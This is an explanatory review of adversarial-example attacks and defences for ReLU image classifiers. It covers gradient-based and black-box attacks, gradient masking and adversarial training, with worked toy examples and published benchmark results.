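# Defences against adversarial examples in ReLU networks and their robustness to black-box attacks

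## ReLU networks, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, carefully chosen changes to every pixel of a photograph, each too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier that had identified the animal correctly get it wrong, often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have been proposing defences ever since. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers soon showed most papers proposing a defence to be incorrect.

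Many of these defences alter the network's nodes, the small units whose outputs the network combines into an answer. Designers have capped those outputs, rounded them, deleted some at random, kept only the largest, smoothed the function that produces them and added noise to them. Often the aim is to deny a useful gradient to an attacker who has the network's weights. The gradient is the list of slopes the attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel. Whether this works as a defence depends on how far the attacker may change the input and what the attacker knows.

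### Nodes, logits and linear regions

A node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result, z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(z, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Layers of these nodes feed into one another, and a last layer without the ReLU produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The important number for an attacker is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The network misclassifies the input when the margin is negative.

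ReLU has a single bend, at zero, and this gives the whole network a simple local structure. Take some input and note which nodes are on (their sum is positive) and which are off. Now move the input a little, but not so far that any node switches. Every node that is on passes its sum along, every node that is off contributes nothing, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. So for as long as the on/off pattern holds, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write this out with a diagonal matrix Σ for each hidden layer, which has a 1 for each node that is on and a 0 for each node that is off. With two hidden layers, the logits near an input x are

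f(x) = Vx + a, with V = W₃ Σ₂ W₂ Σ₁ W₁

where the W's are the layers' weight matrices and a collects the biases. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a flat-sided region with at most one side per hidden node, and the field calls it a linear region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so nobody can check them all in a network of practical size. Finding V for one particular input, though, costs little more than running the network once.

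A network with two inputs and two nodes is enough to show this. Suppose class A is correct, its logit is h₁, and class B's logit is h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)
margin = h₁ − h₂

At the input (0.6, 0.5) the two sums are 0.7 and 0.4, so both nodes are on and the margin is 0.3. Around that point the margin is 3x₁ − 3x₂, and its gradient is (3, −3). The formula differs in other regions. If x₁ is positive and x₂ is less than half of it, only h₁ is on and the margin is 2x₁ − x₂. Around (−1, −1) both nodes are off, so the margin and its gradient are both zero, and an attacker who relies on the gradient can't tell which way to move the input.

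### The perturbation budget and robust accuracy

Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example as a changed input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of a natural input x and that the model misclassifies. The number ε, called the perturbation budget, is meaningful only for a specified measure of distance, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the norm and the radius as part of what "robust" means. The two common choices of norm are the max norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Euclidean length (ℓ₂). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual max-norm budget is 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, it is often 0.3.

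In the two-node network, moving the input from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.54, 0.56) changes each coordinate by 0.06 and flips the label from A to B. The sums become 0.52 and 0.58, so the margin is −0.06. Moving by (−t, +t) gives a margin of 0.3 − 6t, so the boundary between the classes lies at t = 0.05. An attacker with a budget of 0.04 cannot change the label, because every permitted input lies in the region where the margin is 3x₁ − 3x₂, and the lowest margin among those inputs is 0.06.

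Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. One can check every permitted input in the toy network by hand, but finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, as Croce and Hein note, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the network misclassifies. Because the attack can miss adversarial examples, the published figure is an upper bound on the accuracy under a perfect attack. Much of the argument over particular defences is about how far the published figure was above that accuracy.

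Small-norm budgets are also a crude model of real attackers, who may be able to make large changes as long as, say, a malicious program still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but defend the budgets because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands small-norm attacks may still fail under those conditions. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful, since an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

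### FGSM and PGD

With the weights in hand, the cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, which training reduces and which is large when the network is wrong. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how fast the loss rises with each input coordinate. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every coordinate by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the two-node network, raising the loss means lowering the margin. The margin's gradient is (3, −3), so the step is (−ε, +ε), and ε = 0.06 gives the point (0.54, 0.56) used above.

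Such tiny changes do so much damage because they add up. In a weighted sum over n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, while the max-norm size of the change stays at ε. Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. With two inputs, only one of the four corners of the ε = 0.06 square around (0.6, 0.5) flips the label; two leave the margin at 0.3 and one raises it to 0.66. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a random corner has almost no chance of flipping the label. On MNIST, FGSM at ε = 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a maxout network, which is piecewise linear like a ReLU network, an error rate of 89.4%.

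Goodfellow and colleagues concluded more broadly that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Taken literally, this is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in trained networks, an input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them has significantly more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. A looser version of the claim may still hold, because a path can cross many region borders while the function bends only slightly at each, as happens at least in random networks.

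If the slope does change along the way, one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Proj clips each coordinate back to within ε of the original input. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful testers run it from several. If it starts from the original input (0.6, 0.5) with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.06, three steps reduce the two-node network's margin from 0.3 to 0.18, 0.06 and then −0.06. The attack does no better than FGSM in this example because the path stays in one region, but it does much better on real networks.

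PGD is only a local search, so it could miss a point elsewhere in the budget with a much higher loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) looked for such points by starting PGD from 100,000 random places around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. This is decent evidence for ordinary ReLU networks and the ones they trained, but it doesn't carry over to a network whose designer has tampered with the gradients.

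The third attack commonly used in evaluations, C&W (after Carlini and Wagner), looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. It maximises the loss minus a penalty on the perturbation's size, and searches over the penalty's weight.

### A theorem about random ReLU networks

Nearby adversarial examples are normal in ReLU networks with random weights, rather than a flaw in a particular set of weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, considered fully connected networks of fixed depth with one output, whose sign is the predicted class. Every weight is drawn independently from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution. The result requires that, as the input dimension d grows, each layer's width becomes a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's, though the width of the last hidden layer still grows without limit. For any fixed non-zero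 input x, with probability tending to 1, following the gradient from x for a Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. They prove this for gradient flow, the continuous limit of gradient descent, and it also holds for gradient descent with small enough steps.

Leaving constants and logarithms aside, ‖x‖/√d is about 3.6% of the input's length for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and about 0.25% for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Attackers could not do much better, because even a single random linear function needs a change of this order to flip its sign (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*).

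The proof compares the size of the output with the length of the gradient. When the input is scaled to length √d, the output is small, at most about √(log d). The gradient is the product of the weight matrices, with the columns for nodes that are off deleted. Because the layers shrink so fast, the remaining columns of each matrix still span the next layer even when a large share has been deleted, which keeps the gradient's length above a fixed constant. Too few nodes switch off along a path of length about √(log d) to change this. Since the output starts small and the gradient's length stays above that constant, a small change to the input can bring the output to zero. In the two-node network, likewise, dividing the margin of 0.3 by the gradient's length of 4.24 gives 0.07, the straight-line distance to the boundary.

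Others soon relaxed the assumptions. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough for networks with two layers. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any constant depth and a wide range of widths. They explained that the functions these networks compute are very close to linear around the input. They also found that a random network whose depth grows fast enough with the input dimension computes something close to a constant function, which has no adversarial examples. The results are nearly complete for convolutional networks, the kind most people use on images. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that adversarial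 examples exist under ReLU but gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single gradient step finds them when the activation is smooth, and they conjecture that the same is true for ReLU.

These results may not hold for trained networks, which are the ones people attack, because training moves the weights far from random. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away from an input of length 28. This suggests that trained networks are vulnerable too, but the test covered only one easy task, and the theorem does not apply to it. Theory for trained networks needs different arguments and so far covers only shallow networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022)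 proves that when the training inputs are few and nearly orthogonal, gradient flow leads a ReLU network with one hidden layer to a solution whose outputs small perturbations can flip, although a far more robust network of the same kind fits the same data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) finds the same for data in well-separated clusters.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, report the most encouraging result in this line of work for defending a network by changing its nodes. They replaced ReLU with a polynomial variant, and the shallow network they trained on clustered data of that kind was robust. So, at least in a simplified setting, the choice of activation can affect the solution that training reaches, which is different from making the gradient hard to use.

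### What the attacker knows

An attacker without the weights may still have a lot of useful information. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes four situations, listed here from most access to least.

| What the attacker has | Name of the attack | At (0.6, 0.5) in the two-node network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, weights and the defence | White-box | The exact gradient, (3, −3) |
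| Class scores for each query | Score-based | The logits, 0.7 and 0.4 |
| The predicted label for each query | Decision-based | "A" |
| Training data, but no queries | Transfer | Nothing; the attacker trains a substitute network and attacks that |

Every row below the white-box row describes a black-box attack. An attacker who sees scores can estimate slopes by comparing nearby queries, and one who sees only labels can still tell which side of the boundary a point is on. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that label-only access deserves more attention than it had received, because deployed systems rarely return scores. Transfer attacks work because an adversarial example built for one network often fools another. With enough queries, an attacker can recover the weights of some ReLU networks, so the rows are less separate than they look.

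Companies do keep weights secret in practice, but security researchers still test defences against attackers who have them. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and a leaked design is hard to replace. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. This allows a defence to use fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. It rules out adding one fixed random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that even when defenders hide their weights, the attacker should at least know the architecture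 and the training algorithm and be able to send queries.

A grey-box test falls short of this standard when the attacker has the original network but doesn't know about the defence added to it. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". They ask for an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence in a serious attempt to break it. Even adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, though the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests.

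A network with no adversarial examples within the budget is safe from every attacker, whatever they know. But a network may still be vulnerable after a white-box attack on it fails, because the attack may have failed because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

### Adversarial training, the standard comparison

Adversarial training has held up well enough to be the standard against which other defences are judged. It means attacking the network while it trains and teaching it the right label for the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on fresh FGSM examples, and a maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle those examples but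 have no resistance to PGD.

They therefore stated the goal as a problem with two levels. Find the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all perturbations δ within the budget.

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the resulting network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tried. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy also depended heavily on what the attacker could access. With seven PGD steps each time, it was 50.0% when the attacker had the weights, 64.2% when the attacker built the examples on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on clean images. The last figure, quoted alone, would make the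 defence look nearly perfect.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% on clean inputs with ordinary training, about eight points more than with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial drop when it compares robust and ordinary models of the same architecture. Accuracy on attacked images has improved slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) put the best CIFAR-10 result at 71% and predicted that current methods would level off near 90%. People also scored around 90% on the attacked images, since roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. Most such figures now come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It includes two versions of PGD, along with Square Attack, which uses queries and no gradients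 (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026).

A new activation function is therefore worth using only if it is more robust than an adversarially trained ReLU network, or makes one more robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds its change to networks that already use adversarial training and reports the gain over the same networks without it. Tramèr and colleagues found that many earlier papers claimed extra robustness from combining their method with adversarial training, when the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone.

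## Why a defence against white-box attackers is tested with black-box queries

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beware the Black-Box* that testing a defence against white-box adversarial examples does not always make black-box tests unnecessary. In cryptography, a system that withstands the stronger attacker needs no second test against the weaker one. White-box attackers are the stronger ones here because they hold the network's weights, so they can query a private copy without limit and do anything a black-box attacker can. A defence that falls to queries alone has therefore also failed against white-box attackers.

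The rule is sound, but white-box tests are often weaker than the name suggests. Testers usually run PGD or another attack that follows the gradient, which is only one of the things an attacker can do with the weights. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails, while a cruder attack that only sends inputs and reads outputs may succeed. If it does, the tester learns that PGD failed for some reason other than robustness.

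### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes adversarial examples hard to find with gradients but doesn't remove them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three forms that a defence's design can cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence includes a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope. Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw random numbers on every run, so the gradient from one draw is a poor guide to the average. The remedy is EOT, which averages over many draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as repeatedly running a second network to clean up the image, because the slopes of all the steps multiply and the product becomes tiny or enormous.

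The paper examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on one of these effects, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two were both forms of adversarial training. The paper also lists five warning signs of masking:

- FGSM does better than PGD. Many small steps should not do worse than one large one, so PGD has probably got stuck.
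- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs. Such an attacker could swap the image for a different one, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random guessing within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

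A defence can mask its gradients without showing all of these signs. Suppose, for example, that a designer defends the two-node network by rounding h₁ and h₂ to the nearest 0.1. At the input (0.6, 0.5) the outputs are already 0.7 and 0.4, so rounding leaves the margin at 0.3. A tiny change in the input does not change the rounded values, so the computed gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD use the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so they never leave the starting point.

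An attacker who can read scores has no such trouble. Moving the input by (−t, +t) with t = 0.04 gives sums of 0.58 and 0.52, which round to 0.6 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.1. With t = −0.04 the sums are 0.82 and 0.28, and the margin is 0.5. The slope between the two queries is

(0.1 − 0.5) / 0.08 = −5

The true slope of the unrounded network is −6, so the estimate is off by a sixth. But it has the right sign, and FGSM uses only the sign. A step of (−0.06, +0.06) then gives rounded outputs of 0.5 and 0.6, so the label flips as it did before the defence.

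Estimating a slope from nearby queries is called the method of finite differences, and the estimate depends on the spacing. At t = ±0.01, both queries return a margin of 0.3, so the estimated slope is zero. The same happens for any spacing below about 0.017, so queries too close together fail for the same reason as the gradient.

The rounded network shows four of the five signs. Black-box queries beat PGD, a larger budget does not help PGD, an unlimited budget does not help it either, and random guessing finds adversarial examples, since about 1% of the points within 0.06 of the input flip the label. The first sign, FGSM outperforming PGD, is absent because the two do equally badly.

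Masking also occurs unintentionally. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network to resist changes measured by the max norm. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) instead attacked it with changes of Euclidean norm up to 2.5, allowing each black-box attack 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | What it uses | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | Gradients | 69.2% |
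| PGD, best of 100 starts | Gradients | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | Scores, to search a fixed set of extreme points | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Scores, to test one direction at a time | 75.8% |
| Bandits | Scores, to estimate the gradient | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Scores, to guide a random search | 2.4% |

A single run of PGD left the network with 69% accuracy, but its real robust accuracy was at most 2.4%. The masking is specific to this measure of distance. Under the max-norm budget of 0.3 that the network was trained for, Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy and the best known white-box attack left 88.13%. Such close agreement between two very different methods is good evidence that the network is robust under that budget.

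### Estimating the gradient from random queries

Finite differences need two queries per input coordinate. That is 6,144 queries for one gradient on a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and PGD needs a fresh gradient at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost with a method called natural evolution strategies, or NES. It runs as follows:

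1. Draw a random vector u, with each coordinate from a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Query the network at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number, and read the score F of the class of interest.
3. Multiply u by the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat for n vectors, add up the results and divide by 2nσ.
5. Take a PGD step with the sign of this estimate, and start again.

This works because, where F is close to linear with gradient g, each pair of queries contributes (g·u)u, and these contributions average to g over all Gaussian vectors. For example, the margin of the unrounded two-node network has gradient (3, −3). The vector (−0.5, 1.2) contributes (2.55, −6.12) and the vector (1.1, 0.3) contributes (2.64, 0.72). Neither contribution is close to the gradient, but their average is (2.6, −2.7). With thousands of coordinates and far fewer vectors, the estimate is much rougher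 because it captures only the part of the gradient that lies along the sampled directions. PGD can still use such rough estimates because it takes many steps.

Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a max-norm budget of 0.05. They attempted the harder task of forcing a specific wrong label, chosen at random for each image. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the network returned only its top label and that label's probability, the attack still succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries.

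The attack also has a version for an attacker who sees no scores. This attacker adds random noise to the image many times, counts how often the model returns the wanted label, and uses the count in place of the score. This version succeeded on 90% of 100 images but needed a median of 2.7 million queries. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that one commercial service charged at the time, a single image would have cost about $6,500. A researcher testing a defence on their own computer avoids this expense, because the queries take only computing time.

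NES can work despite some masking because it estimates the slope of the average score over a cloud of points around x, and averaging smooths out steps in the score. If the cloud fits within one step, every pair of queries returns the same score and the estimate is zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues list finite-difference attacks among those that masking can defeat, and their own attack does not use slopes.

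### Random search with squares

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each of which shifts every colour channel by +ε or −ε. The attack then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel, and queries the network. It keeps the change if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and the attack stops when the label flips or the queries run out.

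Successful max-norm perturbations usually push almost every pixel to the edge of the budget, so the attack tries only those values. It changes square patches because image networks begin with small square filters that slide across the picture, and a square covers more whole filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On an ImageNet network, squares with one sign per channel took 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs took 401. On another network the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images where the attack succeeded.

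The attack relies on changes in the model's scores. It keeps a step only if the margin falls, so on a wide plateau it rejects every step. Random noise in the scores can also make it keep a useless step, because the margin may appear to fall when it hasn't. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of the search converges, but only for smooth functions, which excludes ReLU networks. The case for using it on ReLU networks is therefore experimental.

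### Following the boundary with labels alone

When the network returns only a label, most queries carry no information. A small move almost anywhere leaves the label unchanged, and only near the boundary between two classes does a small move make a difference. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, therefore keep their attack on the boundary and shorten its distance from the original input x*:

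1. Start from any input that the network misclassifies, for example x* with heavy random noise added.
2. Search for the boundary on the line between that input and x*, by testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the label changes.
3. From the boundary point, try many small steps in random directions. Count a direction as +1 if the step lands on the misclassified side and −1 if it does not, multiply each direction by its count, and average.
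4. Move along this average, deeper into the misclassified side, and go back to step 2.

The average in step 3 points roughly straight away from the boundary, as the gradient would. In the unrounded two-node network, an attacker might start at (0.2, 0.5), which the network labels B, and search along the line to the original at (0.6, 0.5). The attacker finds the boundary at (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.1 from the original. A step of length 0.1 straight away from the boundary then leads to (0.43, 0.57). Searching from there towards the original, the attacker finds the boundary again at about (0.53, 0.53), which is 0.077 from the original. The smallest possible distance is 0.071.

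The Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, also moved along the boundary, but it discarded every random step that landed on the wrong side. HopSkipJump uses those steps to estimate the direction. According to *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJump had a higher success rate and a smaller median perturbation than the Boundary Attack and another label-only method, and it did better against several MNIST defences when all three had the same number of queries.

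Masking that leaves the labels unchanged does not affect this attack, because the attack uses only labels, not gradients or scores. But if a defence adds noise, the same point near the boundary can get different labels on different queries, and the search in step 2 can end at the wrong point. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated direction becomes exact as the test steps shrink, but the proof assumes that the slope changes smoothly near the boundary. In a ReLU network, this assumption fails wherever the boundary crosses from one linear region into another. Even when the assumptions hold, the method converges to a point where no small move along the boundary gives a closer adversarial example, though a closer one may exist elsewhere.

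### Training a substitute on queried labels

The fourth method uses queries to copy the network rather than to attack it. Mahmood and colleagues take the procedure from Papernot and colleagues (2017). The attacker starts with some images, queries the target for their labels and trains a substitute network on those labels. Because the attacker knows the substitute's weights, they can compute its gradients and use them to shift every image by a fixed amount in the direction that most raises the score of its label. The attacker adds the shifted images to the originals, gets their labels from the target and trains the substitute again. Each round doubles the number of images. After the last round, the attacker runs PGD or any other white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target.

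This needs only labels, and all the queries come before the attack, so attacking another image requires no more of them. It also avoids masking in the target, because the attacker follows the gradients of a different network. However, it relies entirely on transfer, and an example that fools the substitute may not fool the target. Ilyas and colleagues note that transfer fails especially often when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The choice of substitute also matters a great deal, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

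### Repairing the gradient with BPDA

Once a black-box attack has revealed masking, an attacker with the weights can usually do better than either attack by repairing the gradient. The standard method is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards, including the component that blocks the gradient, then replaces that component with a smooth function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient backwards from the output.

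In the rounded two-node network, the natural replacement for the rounding step is to leave the number unrounded, since a rounded number is close to the original. The backward pass then gives the gradient (3, −3), and a single FGSM step with ε = 0.06 flips the label. The forward pass still has to use the real rounding step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using the smooth replacement in both passes was many times less effective against one defence and did not work against another.

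Thermometer encoding, one of the nine ICLR defences, showed a warning sign before it was broken. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 against a white-box attack they had built for it. But in their own evaluation, a transfer attack from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%. The transfer attack did more damage with less access to the network, which is the second warning sign on the list. BPDA, using a ramp in place of each jump from zero to one, reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

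BPDA needs a good replacement. Against Defense-GAN, which swaps each image for a similar one produced by a generative network, it succeeded only 45% of the time, although the paper that introduced BPDA argues that the principle behind the defence offers no protection. The tester has to understand the defence well enough to choose the replacement, and a poor choice again makes the defence look more robust than it is. Query attacks require far less understanding of the defence, so they are a good first check.

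### Nine defences tested through a substitute

Mahmood and colleagues asked whether defences that designers had tested mostly against white-box attacks also help against black-box ones. They rebuilt nine defences published in 2018 or later, using the same training data and, wherever possible, the same underlying network. They left out adversarial training to measure what each defence contributed by itself. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

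They tested each defence against two kinds of attacker. One trained a substitute model on the original data and labels, without querying the defence. The other, which they call adaptive, had between 1% and 100% of the original training data and trained the substitute on labels queried from the defence. Both then ran six white-box attacks on the substitute, each once to cause any wrong label and once to cause a particular one. They scored each defence by its accuracy on the resulting images minus the accuracy of an undefended network under the same attack.

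When the attacker had all the training data, seven of the nine defences on each dataset improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points, even under the attack where they did best. Buffer Zones, which rejects an image unless several networks all agree on its label, improved by at least 25 points on both datasets. The Odds Are Odd, a statistical test for suspicious images, did so only on CIFAR-10, and Barrage of Random Transforms, which distorts the image at random before classifying it, only on Fashion-MNIST. All three lowered accuracy on clean images, by between 3 and 22 points depending on the dataset and the version of the defence. Buffer Zones and The Odds Are Odd also had an advantage in this kind of test, because the attacker cannot train a substitute model on images that the defence refuses to label.

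For defences built into the nodes, the most important result concerns k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers had claimed that it resists transfer attacks better than ReLU. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found it less accurate than the undefended ReLU network under all twelve attacks by the adaptive attacker with full data. Under one strong attack, a version of PGD with momentum, the undefended network kept 25.9% accuracy and k-winners-take-all kept 13.5%. When the same attack was run without queried labels, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, 38.4% and 38.5%, so a test without queries would not have shown the difference.

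Mahmood and colleagues attribute the poor result to their k-winners-take-all network's accuracy on clean images, which was about five points lower because of a difference in software. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since the gap was as large as 17 points under some attacks. But they make a convincing broader argument that if a new activation leaves the network classifying ordinary images almost exactly as before, there is little reason to expect its adversarial examples to disappear.

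The 25-point threshold is arbitrary, and for some attacks no defence could have reached it, because the undefended network already classified 99% of the images correctly. The study also left out attacks that rely on queries alone, such as Square Attack and HopSkipJump, on the grounds that even slight randomness defeats them. That is a fair reason for skipping them on Barrage of Random Transforms, but a weak one for k-winners-take-all, which involves no randomness. Tramèr and colleagues had already suggested that a query attack might work well against k-winners-take-all. All the study's figures therefore come from transfer attacks that use one small substitute design, and a better black-box attack could lower them.

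### Black-box attacks on strong adversarially trained networks

Black-box attacks succeed much less often against networks whose robustness is real. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran more than a dozen of these attacks against adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. They used 5,000 images and a max-norm budget of 4/255. The table shows each attack's success rate against three of the networks. The transfer attacks used an ordinary network as the substitute.

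| Target network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Best pure transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 50.5% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| Swin-L, with heavy data augmentation and pretraining | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.1% |

Most of the same attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and one transfer attack reached 90%. Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a strong baseline for systems that people can only query, and that resistance to AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to resistance to black-box attacks.

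In the first two columns, AutoAttack's total should be at least as high as Square Attack's whether or not the gradients are masked, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack and counts an image as broken if any of its parts succeeds. The size of the gap is informative, however. On Swin-L it is about 17 points, and those extra successes must come from the parts of AutoAttack that use gradients, so the gradients of these networks evidently do lead to adversarial examples. Running only Square Attack would have missed two thirds of the images that AutoAttack broke.

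The transfer figures are very low partly because the substitutes were poorly chosen. BASES is an attack that combines several substitutes with a few queries. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained substitutes, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against an undefended network, the robust substitutes did worse, by 35 points on average. BlackboxBench, a 2025 benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, also found that adversarial examples transfer better between networks trained in similar ways. So when someone publishes a robust network, attackers gain a better substitute for attacking later robust networks.

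Even among networks without obvious masking, the white-box ranking does not determine the black-box one. The second most robust network on the AutoAttack ranking combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to recover accuracy on clean images. Several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against networks with plain adversarial training that ranked far below it. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, because adversarial examples built on ordinary substitutes work well against it.

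### What a passed test proves

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, because anyone can check the adversarial example, whether the attacker found it with gradients, scores or chance. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings and this many queries, found nothing. The MNIST network with 2.4% accuracy under Square Attack had 94.9% under SignHunter, which is also a query attack. SignHunter tries only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, and these are a tiny part of what a Euclidean budget allows. A designer who had run only SignHunter and PGD would have had no reason from the query test to doubt the PGD result, since PGD lowered accuracy more than SignHunter did.

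Testers can reduce this risk by running several different attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. If one attack succeeds on half the test images and another succeeds on the other half, each on its own leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the best attack for each image for this reason.

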